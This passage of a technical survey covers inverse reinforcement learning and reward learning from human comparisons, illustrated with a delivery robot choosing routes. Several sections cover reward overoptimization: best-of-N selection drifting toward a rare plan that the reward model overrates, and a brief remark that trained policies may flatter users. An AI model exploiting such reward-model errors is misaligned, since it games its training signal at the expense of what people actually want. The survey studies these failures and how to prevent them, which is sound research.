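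When the rewards aren't observed, the only evidence in favour of a plan is that the person chose it. If the person chooses plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time, a maximum entropy model that reproduces those frequencies has to score A about 2.2 points above B, because e^2.2 ≈ 9. An exact planner using those scores then always picks A.

If the person picks A every morning, training can even make correct weights wrong. In this example, the online gradient method starts from the true penalty of 2 minutes per close pass, with the same step size as before. The robot picks B and the person picks A, which has 3 more close passes, so the penalty falls to 1.7. It falls again to 1.4 and then to 1.1, where the robot also picks A and the updates stop. The suboptimality loss has dropped from 2 to 0, but the true regret has risen from 0 to 2. The method made these updates even though the estimate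 loss was −2 at the start, which means the robot was doing better than the person.

Occasional mistakes are less serious than mistakes that mostly go in one direction. If the person picked B on nine mornings and A on the tenth, the same maximum entropy model would still rank B first.

### Preference or mistake

An obvious remedy is to learn the person's mistakes along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias. An observer sees only the behaviour that results. At least three descriptions fit someone who picks plan A every morning:

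- They think a close pass is as bad as losing 1 minute, and they choose well.
- They think it is as bad as losing 2 minutes, but they notice only half of the close passes.
- They dislike saving time and enjoy close passes, with weights of (−1, 1), and they always pick the plan they like least.

The robot should follow A if the first description is right, B if the second is, and C if the third is. But all three people would make the same choices in every building, so watching for longer wouldn't show which description is right. Ordinary ambiguity in IRL is milder, because observing more choices among other plans can narrow the range of possible penalties.

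Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. They combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so it mostly shows that the engineers have to make some assumption.

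More surprisingly, they claim that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that produces a planner and a reward matching the person's behaviour needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour, so no matching pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for certain matching pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as a matching pair can be. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximizes the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This second pair implies that the person never makes mistakes, so a robot that adopted its reward would copy everything they did. Reversing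 the signs of both the planner and the reward also preserves the behaviour and adds little length, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

The theorems show only that these odd pairs are at most a constant longer than the shortest pair, and the constant depends on the programming language. The true pair could still be the shortest if the most compact way to describe people's behavior is to describe what they want and how they pursue it. A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so if reversing the signs took 10 more bits, the opposite reward would be about 1,000 times less likely than the true one.

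Armstrong and Mindermann think the true pair is much longer than the odd ones. It has to specify many details that the behaviour doesn't determine, such as the exact size of each bias, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. But they state this only as a conjecture, so their case against simplicity is weaker than their case against inference without assumptions.

Inferring rewards from a demonstrator who makes mistakes requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Asking the person whether plan A was a mistake would help, but the engineers would have to assume the answer is reliable, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

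### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Most IRL methods make their normative assumption by fixing the planner in advance. They commonly assume that the person is optimal, or that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors are harmless, meaning that the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one. No error is harmless in general for the optimality model, many kinds are harmless for the Boltzmann model, and the maximum causal entropy model, a version of maximum entropy IRL for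 random dynamics, lies in between.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a stricter test, which requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly. The maximum causal entropy model passes if it is wrong only about how random the demonstrator is. For example, if the demonstrator is twice as random as the engineers assume, the engineers will learn weights of (0.5, −1) instead of (1, −2), which rank the plans in the same order. The model isn't robust to any other kind of error by this test.

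None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose a person values a benefit 10% less for every step of delay, but the model assumes 1%. The person chooses 2 points now over 10 points in 20 steps, because the later benefit is worth only about 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 points to them now. The model assumes that a benefit keeps 82% of its value over 20 steps, so it infers that the later benefit is at most about 2.4 points, not 10.

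### When mistakes are rare

One way to weaken the assumption of an optimal demonstrator is to limit the total damage from their mistakes. Sakaue and colleagues allow arbitrary choices and write Δ for the total true value that the person loses over T rounds. The robot's total shortfall from the person is then at most of order

d log T + √(Δ · d log T)

where d is the number of features. Their method runs several copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and combines them, so it doesn't need to know Δ in advance.

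The guarantee compares the robot with what the person did, so the robot's regret against the best plan can be larger by Δ. If the person picks A instead of B on one morning in 100, Δ grows by an average of 0.02 minutes a day. The robot's shortfall from the person averages out to zero in the long run, so its average regret is eventually at most about 0.02 minutes a day. If the person picks A every morning, the guarantee permits a regret of 2 minutes every day.

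*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* limits the number of mistakes instead of the total loss they cause, for tasks such as choosing 5 items out of 20. Each choice implies that some items have larger weights than others. If one choice implies that item 2 has a larger weight than item 3 and a later choice implies the opposite, at least one of them was a mistake. The contradiction doesn't show which, so the method discards everything it has learned and starts again. With C mistakes, the total regret is of order (C + 1) d log d, and the method doesn't require C as an input. A person who always makes the same mistake never contradicts themselves, so the method would learn the mistake as a preference.

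### Doing better on every feature

Engineers often know which features are good and which are bad, even if they don't know how to trade them off. Syed and Schapire used this knowledge in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Their learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator across all feature weights that have the right signs and whose sizes add up to 1.

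Suppose the person alternates between plans A and C, averaging 5 minutes saved and 2 close passes a day. If the robot matched these feature counts, its average true reward would be 1. Plan B's true reward is 4. It saves 1 more minute and has 1 fewer close pass, so it is better under any weights that are positive for minutes saved and negative for close passes.

The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the guaranteed advantage equals the smallest suboptimality loss that any weights with the right signs can achieve. The engineers can therefore detect when the person could have done better on every feature at once, because this smallest loss is then above zero.

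Knowing that saving time is good and close passes are bad doesn't help the robot if the person always picks A. No available plan saves as much time as A with fewer close passes, so the robot has no guaranteed way to improve on A and copies it. This knowledge lets the robot detect needless delays or close passes, but not a badly judged trade-off between the two.

Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, builds a similar idea into a training loss. He orients every feature so that larger is better, requires non-negative weights, and looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the demonstrated option x on every feature. The outperformance suboptimality loss is

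(highest learned score of any option) − (highest learned score of any option that matches or beats x on every feature)

The ordinary suboptimality loss subtracts the score of x itself. The new loss doesn't need the true weights either, but it takes a second call to the planner.

The suboptimality and outperformance losses differ if the person demonstrates a new plan D, which saves 5 minutes with 1 close pass. D is a slower version of B, so no positive weights make it the best plan. If the weights' absolute values add up to 1, the suboptimality loss is 0.33 at the true penalty of 2 minutes, but falls to its minimum of 0.14 at a penalty of 6. B and C tie at that penalty, so the robot might choose C and save no time. The outperformance loss is zero for every penalty between 4/3 and 6, where B is the best plan.

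Kitaoka compared the two losses in five experiments, using three optimization methods for each. Two experiments used synthetic data, one used film ratings, and two used collections of research papers. In the paper-selection tasks, the demonstrated choice was a real set of cited or citing papers, represented by how thoroughly it covered each word. The score was the learned option's total shortfall from the demonstrated one, summed over the features where it was worse and then averaged. The table shows how often the outperformance loss won, tied and lost.

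| Task | Projected subgradient | Online Newton step | MetaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack (synthetic) | 241 / 9 / 0 | 75 / 27 / 148 | 230 / 4 / 16 |
| Machine scheduling (synthetic) | 24 / 51 / 0 | 30 / 42 / 3 | 28 / 47 / 0 |
| Film selection (MovieLens) | 97 / 2 / 1 | 45 / 23 / 32 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Paper selection (Cora) | 92 / 2 / 6 | 59 / 19 / 22 | 72 / 11 / 17 |
| Paper selection (ogbn-arxiv) | 81 / 15 / 4 | 74 / 22 / 4 | 63 / 30 / 7 |

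The new loss won more often than it lost in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the knapsack problem with the Newton step, which Kitaoka thinks had not converged within the allowed number of planner calls. He made the knapsack demonstrations by taking optimal selections and reducing each item's quantity by 1 with 20% probability. With the subgradient method, the new loss matched or beat every demonstration in 76–98% of runs, depending on the number of items. The ordinary loss did so in at most 16%.

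These results are a fair test of the loss as a training method, but they are weaker evidence about regret, because the score measures what the new loss is designed to optimize and is computed on the 20 observations used for training. Kitaoka proves that the chance of failure in a new situation shrinks roughly in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of features and N is the number of observations, but with 20 of each, his bound is above 1 and provides no guarantee.

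The loss is also harder to minimize than the ordinary one because it isn't convex, and it can be zero even when the weights contain no information. For example, when the task is to choose 5 items out of 20, equal weights make every selection tie, so the loss is zero. And if the person always picks A, the only option that matches or beats A on every feature is A itself. The loss is then identical to the ordinary one, and the robot copies the mistake.

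### Ranked demonstrations and declared limits

To correct a bad trade-off, the engineers need some information about how good the demonstrations are, such as a ranking. Suppose the person has shown plans A, C and D, and someone ranks D above A and A above C. D beats A only if the penalty is above 5/3 minutes, and A beats C only if it is below 2.5 minutes. Plan B is best for every penalty in between, so the robot chooses it although nobody demonstrated it.

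Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to neural networks in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, with a method called T-REX. It fits a reward that scores higher-ranked demonstrations higher, then trains a policy on that reward. They tested it on three simulated locomotion tasks, using sets of demonstrations each capped at a different level of skill. On two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level. The demonstrator no longer has to be optimal, but the rankings have to be right, and the pattern in them has to continue beyond the best demonstration.

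Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that rankings don't help when several demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. They replace the ranking with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Each limit rules out some rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit.

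For example, one person always shows plan A and another always shows plan C. The engineers declare that A is at most 2.5 minutes worse than the best plan and that C is at most 4.5 minutes worse. The limit on A rules out penalties above about 2.2, and the limit on C rules out penalties below 1.5. The robot picks B throughout the remaining range, so it chooses the right plan even though both demonstrators were bad. If the engineers had declared A optimal, as ordinary IRL does, they would have ruled out every penalty above 4/3.

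Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards can be nearly correct even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators' limitations differ enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods have a fixed error while their own method's error becomes as small as desired.

In one experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured suboptimality loss, which is how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. With their method, this loss fell from 0.389 with 1 demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Because this loss is measured for the truly best policy, it doesn't bound the true regret of the learned policy.

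They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators used only one tool correctly and made errors with the rest. When trained on all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to reward the errors that most demonstrators made.

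The weak point of this approach is choosing the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose rules out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but the robot's engineers would first need a way to score that performance.

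## Does predicting people's comparisons lead to good decisions?

Recognizing a good plan is often easier than demonstrating one, so the robot's engineers could describe two plans to the person and ask which is better. Developers of language models commonly learn rewards from such answers. To do this, the engineers need a model that relates the person's answers to rewards.

### From answers to scores

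The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the person prefers B to A is

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In this model, people compare plans by their total rewards, and how often they prefer one plan depends only on the difference between those rewards. If the true rewards are 4 for plan B and 2 for plan A, the person prefers B 88% of the time. People might instead compare how far each plan falls short of the best one.

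Training adjusts the learned reward r̂ to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give, the cross-entropy loss for one answer is

log(1 + exp(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)))

If the person prefers B to A, this loss is 0.13 under the true weights and 1.31 under the weights (1, −1), which put A ahead by 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, is two-stage learning. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reward that leads to the wrong plan can have a lower loss on the comparisons than one that leads to the right plan, as with the logistic loss on demonstrations.

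### Rankings from recorded costs

Decision-focused learning can also use comparisons, but it takes them from the recorded objective. In a 2022 paper on ranking losses, Mandi and colleagues treat the possible solutions of an optimization problem as items to rank, and train a model to order them as the true costs do.

One of their examples amounts to a firm that can accept either, both or neither of two jobs. The first job would cost it 2 and the second would earn it 5, so it should accept only the second. One forecast has the first job earning 1 and the second costing 1. Another has the first costing 5 and the second earning 11. Both forecasts have a squared error of 45, but the first leads the firm to accept only the wrong job, with a regret of 7, while the second leads to the right choice. A pairwise ranking loss compares the truly best solution with each alternative and adds up the amounts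 by which the forecast puts alternatives ahead. This loss is 4 for the first forecast and 0 for the second.

Their listwise loss converts the true and predicted costs of all solutions into two sets of probabilities and takes the cross-entropy between them. With only two solutions, this is the average Bradley–Terry loss over infinitely many answers from someone whose rewards are the true costs with the sign reversed. On shortest-path problems where the costs depended on the features in a strongly nonlinear way, the listwise loss led to lower average regret than two-stage learning (12.4% versus 28.5%). Where the relationship was linear, both had an average regret of about 15.5%.

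During training, Mandi and colleagues sometimes solve a problem with the current predictions and add the result to the pool of solutions they rank. If the model overrates a bad solution, the solver tends to find it, and they can then use the true costs to rank it correctly. But the robot's engineers can rank only the plans that someone has judged.

### A rare plan with a high score

Suppose the robot has a fourth plan, E, which goes through the staff kitchen. It saves 12 minutes but makes 6 close passes, so its true reward is 0. In the last 1,000 days, the robot followed A, B and C 330 times each and E only 10 times. The engineers now use a neural network that scores each plan directly. It gives A, B and C their true rewards but gives E a score of 5.

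Over the logged days, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25. The network misorders only about 2% of pairs of different plans drawn from the log. But an exact planner using the network chooses E every day, with a regret of 4. If E had appeared on only 1 day in 1,000, the mean squared error would have been about 0.025 and the regret would still have been 4.

A single comparison can cause such an error. Suppose the person compares E with C once and never compares E with anything else. Both plans are worth 0, so the person picks E half the time. If they pick E, raising its score always lowers the loss, so training pushes the score to the top of the allowed range and the robot chooses E. If they pick C, training pushes E's score to the bottom and the robot chooses B. The expected regret is about 2, and more comparisons among A, B and C don't reduce it.

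Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward model can predict comparisons well and still lead to poor decisions, even when the reward is linear in d known features and people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With high probability, the squared error in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the data, is at most of order d/n after n comparisons, so it approaches zero as n grows. Yet they construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that is best under the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

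A small average error guarantees low regret if the data include every plan often enough. Suppose each plan makes up at least a share p of the log and the mean squared error is ε². Regret can't exceed the error on the best plan plus the error on the chosen plan, so it is at most √(2ε²/p). If the log contained the four plans equally often, a mean squared error of 0.25 would limit regret to 1.41. The smallest possible mistake, choosing A over B, has a regret of 2, so the robot would have to choose B. Language model developers can't rely on this argument, because there are far too many possible answers for each to make up a useful share of the data.

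### Staying close to the data

Zhu and colleagues propose choosing pessimistically. They consider every reward that fits the comparisons reasonably well and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. With only one comparison involving E, the robot can't rule out that E is very bad, so it prefers B. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also argue that pessimism is a reason to use the usual RLHF penalty, which keeps the language model near answers that the data cover.

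The strength of the optimization also matters. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple alternative to further training, in which a language model generates N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For the robot, this means drawing N plans at random, in proportion to how often each appears in the log, and following the one the network scores highest.

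| Plans drawn | Average true reward | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

With 8 draws, the robot usually finds B and rarely finds E, but with 500 it almost always finds E. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling can get worse in this way once N passes a critical value, and they observed the same pattern in language models answering grade-school math problems.

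Their own algorithm relies on a quantity called coverage. The coverage of a policy π is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) over the plans x that π chooses, where π₀ is the starting policy. A policy that always follows B has a coverage of 1/0.33 ≈ 3, while one that always follows E has a coverage of 100. The algorithm in effect subtracts a multiple of coverage from the learned score, which is the same as penalizing the χ² divergence between π and π₀. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of coverage, the robot's best policy chooses B 92% of the time and E 8% of the time, for an average true reward of 3.7. The algorithm's performance also doesn't deteriorate as N grows.

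The penalty in RLHF is usually the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio and so penalizes rare plans less. In the robot example, the best setting of the KL penalty gives an average true reward of 3.5, and the best setting of the χ² penalty gives 3.8. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the χ² penalty to occupancy measures in MDPs. It includes a proof that the penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, which the learner never sees, and reports that the χ² penalty often did better than KL in its tests. But engineers can't tell which setting is best without the true rewards, so they may leave the robot in the kitchen by making the penalty too weak, or keep it behaving as it did before by making the penalty too strong.

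No penalty helps if the best answer is the rare one. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that works from the learned reward and the starting policy, there are cases with a regret of at least

¼ · √(coverage of the good policy × mean squared error)

for coverage of 16 or more. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the typical error of the reward model is 0.1, and the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time. The coverage is then 100, and the method may lose at least 0.25. Pessimism protects against rare plans that the model overrates, but it can't reveal which of the rare plans are good.

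### A reward model in the role of the truth

To measure regret in a language model, researchers need a true reward, so they often treat the scores of a strong reward model, sometimes called the "gold" model, as what people really want. They use the gold model to relabel the training comparisons, fit weaker proxy models to those labels, and then score the resulting policies with the gold model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used this design with a model called ArmoRM as the true, or gold, reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while preserving their order, so the sixth was perfectly accurate. They used each of the six to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with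 less accurate ones.

The reason is that reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps, which are smaller when the scores vary less among the answers the policy is likely to give. Suppose a reward model scores plans A, B and C at 0.02, 0.04 and 0. The order is right, but if the robot starts by choosing each plan a third of the time, the step towards B is only 1% as large as it would be with the true rewards. Scaling up all the scores would solve this in the robot's case. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, but a model can still give nearly equal scores to the likely answers if its scores differ widely only among unlikely ones. They prove that as the variance of the scores falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of that variance.

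| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

These correlations come from six reward models after one pass through the training prompts, and the researchers designed one of the six to be accurate and slow, so we shouldn't assume that the correlations are negative in general. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because training on inaccurate rewards eventually makes the policy worse. For an exact planner or best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model would be ideal. The results therefore show that accuracy is a limited guide to what a particular training procedure will do.

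Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors improve training. In one example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first concentrates on it and then stalls. With a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer. A true decision loss would count this error in the reward model's favor, because it would score the policy that training actually produces.

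They used this idea to define a harm-aware version of accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's current average, because training will tend to move away from that answer anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also calculated a regret for the choice of reward model, defined as the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the most accurate reward model.

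That calculation gives a decision loss, but only relative to ArmoRM. If ArmoRM and the proxies all score confident answers above correct ones, their shared mistake counts as success in the experiment. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different gold model and with a GPT model as judge, and found similar trends. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of ArmoRM, but none of these tests measured the loss by the judgments of the people whose wishes the reward is meant to represent.

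### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Developers can also use each reward model to train a language model or select answers, then measure how good the resulting answers are. Malik and colleagues did this to check their benchmark. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose.

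The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, whose average score on nine tasks was 54.1. Very weak reward models produced worse policies than the rest, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with scores of about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they were built on a different base model from the policy's. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an answer. Best-of-16 selection can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so errors about very rare answers have little effect, which may be why its results are easier to predict.

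Other studies found that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This pair shows that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different decisions, though not how often that happens.

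A better benchmark may narrow the gap between predicting comparisons and making good decisions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, claims that its scores correlate significantly better with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. How much this helps depends on how well the measure of policy quality reflects what each person wants.

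Tasks with checkable answers show whether a policy solves mathematics problems, but not whether it flatters its users or gives harmful advice. When another language model judges the policy, the judge's errors can resemble the reward model's. To limit this risk, *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates the trained policies with judges that are independent of the reward models. It also keeps the prompts, starting policy and training settings the same, so any difference between the policies should come from the reward model or chance. Even then, a full training run yields only a few scores for each reward model. Developers can use these scores to choose among finished reward models, but not to work out how to change the millions of weights inside one.

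## Can people judge regret directly?

The engineers can't compute the robot's regret without the true reward, but a person watching the robot may be able to sense it. Someone who complains that the robot handled a delivery badly usually means that it could have done better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people also judge in this way when they compare two pieces of behaviour, preferring the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour even if it didn't collect more reward.

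### Equal reward, unequal regret

People often compare short clips of behaviour, called segments, instead of complete plans. The Bradley–Terry model usually scores a segment by the reward collected in it, its partial return. Knox and colleagues use the segment's regret instead. Write V*(s) for the optimal value of a state, which is the most reward that anyone could expect to collect from there on. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment σ is

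regret(σ) = V*(start) − [reward in σ + V*(end)]

and the probability that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

The main example is a task in which every step gives a reward of −1. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its destination, so V*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose between them at random. But the first clip ends 3 steps from the destination and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends 7 steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

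When results are partly random, a good decision can turn out badly. The general formula therefore takes the optimal value of the state minus the expected value of the chosen action at each step, and adds up these differences. Luck doesn't affect the result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

The two models give the same result for the robot's complete plans. Plans A and B start from the same situation and leave nothing more to collect, so their difference in regret (2 versus 0) is the same size as their difference in reward (2 versus 4). The regret model can give a different result for clips that begin or end in different situations.

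To train with this model, the engineers compute each segment's regret under the learned reward and adjust the reward until the predicted answers match the recorded ones. Self-scored regret was always zero because the plan being scored was already the best one under the learned reward. Here the segments come from elsewhere, so their regret under the learned reward can be above zero, and the person's answers are evidence about whether that regret is correct. But the loss still measures how accurately the answers are predicted, so it can be low even when the planner picks a rare plan whose learned reward is too high.

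### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. This means that if people compared every pair of segments infinitely often, any reward that fitted their answers perfectly would have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The proof works because a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the segments people rank highest reveal all the optimal actions. The answers don't have to follow the logistic formula, as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and are indifferent when the regrets are equal.

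Comparisons by partial return don't always contain this information. Suppose the robot can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, someone who always prefers the higher reward ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last, so their answers don't show whether the robot should gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11 and playing safe if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

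Random variation in the answers can help with the gamble, because how often each answer occurs then depends on the size of the prize. But even with this variation, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. If the penalty of 1 point per step became a reward of 1 point, the robot would do best by never reaching its destination, yet the partial-return model would predict the same answers. With one-step segments, partial return also contains no information about the discount factor.

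The regret model also did better with limited data. Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery tasks and had each model learn from answers it generated itself. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies in 83 tasks and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested how real people answer, using a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They taught these amounts to 143 people recruited online, let them drive the van, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They discarded 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it.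 This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

| Model of the answers | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Reward, start value and end value with fitted weights | 0.548 |

The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did, but its loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the person's answer a probability of only about 56%. In the last model in the table, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value, when the reward in the segment has a weight of 1. The regret model assumes 1 and −1, so it misses that people in the study gave nearly the expected weight to where the van ended up but only about half the expected weight to what it could have achieved from where it started.

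The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and used them to plan. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model almost always had the higher average return. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model.

The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. With the first batch alone, it scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, compared with 0.999 for the regret model. The second batch included segments in which the van finished early, and removing only those segments returned the partial-return model's score to −12.7. One would expect this if the model hadn't learned whether an extra step was good or bad.

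The researchers taught everyone in the study the true reward, so the results show how people turn a known reward into answers in one small game. They are weaker evidence about the delivery robot example, where nobody has told the person how many minutes a close pass is worth.

### An advantage in place of a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that, if people do judge by regret, developers who assume partial return learn the optimal advantage of each action rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is the action's expected value minus that of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for all others. A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

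Planning with the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the task where the robot loses 1 point per step, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The highest possible total is 0, which the robot gets by always taking the best action. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites this equivalence as a way to recover the optimal policy from regret-based answers with a partial-return learner.

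A learned advantage is only approximate, and the comparisons may not determine a constant added to every advantage. If every learned advantage is 1.5 too high, a step towards the destination scores 1.5 and a step away scores -0.5. The robot therefore gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and a planner that maximizes the total would repeat this loop forever instead of delivering anything. A robot that took the action with the highest learned advantage would still go straight to its destination.

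In 1,080 runs with simulated answers in small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that these two ways of using the learned advantage performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total reward and whether the best policy finished the task. Including segments that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

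They also offer a new interpretation of language model training. Developers usually fit a reward to single replies and then maximize it as if each reply ended the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned number is a reward, since a reply can affect what happens later. If the number is an advantage, it already includes those later effects, so choosing the reply with the highest number is correct. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing that with the best alternative outcome.

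### A policy without a reward model

If comparisons reveal advantages, a learner can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the best policy keeps some randomness. The optimal advantage and the optimal policy π* then determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where α sets the amount of randomness. They replace the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms, so the loss for one comparison is

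log(1 + exp(α Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(a | s) − α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(a | s)))

where Σ⁺ is the sum over the preferred segment and Σ⁻ the sum over the other one. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones.

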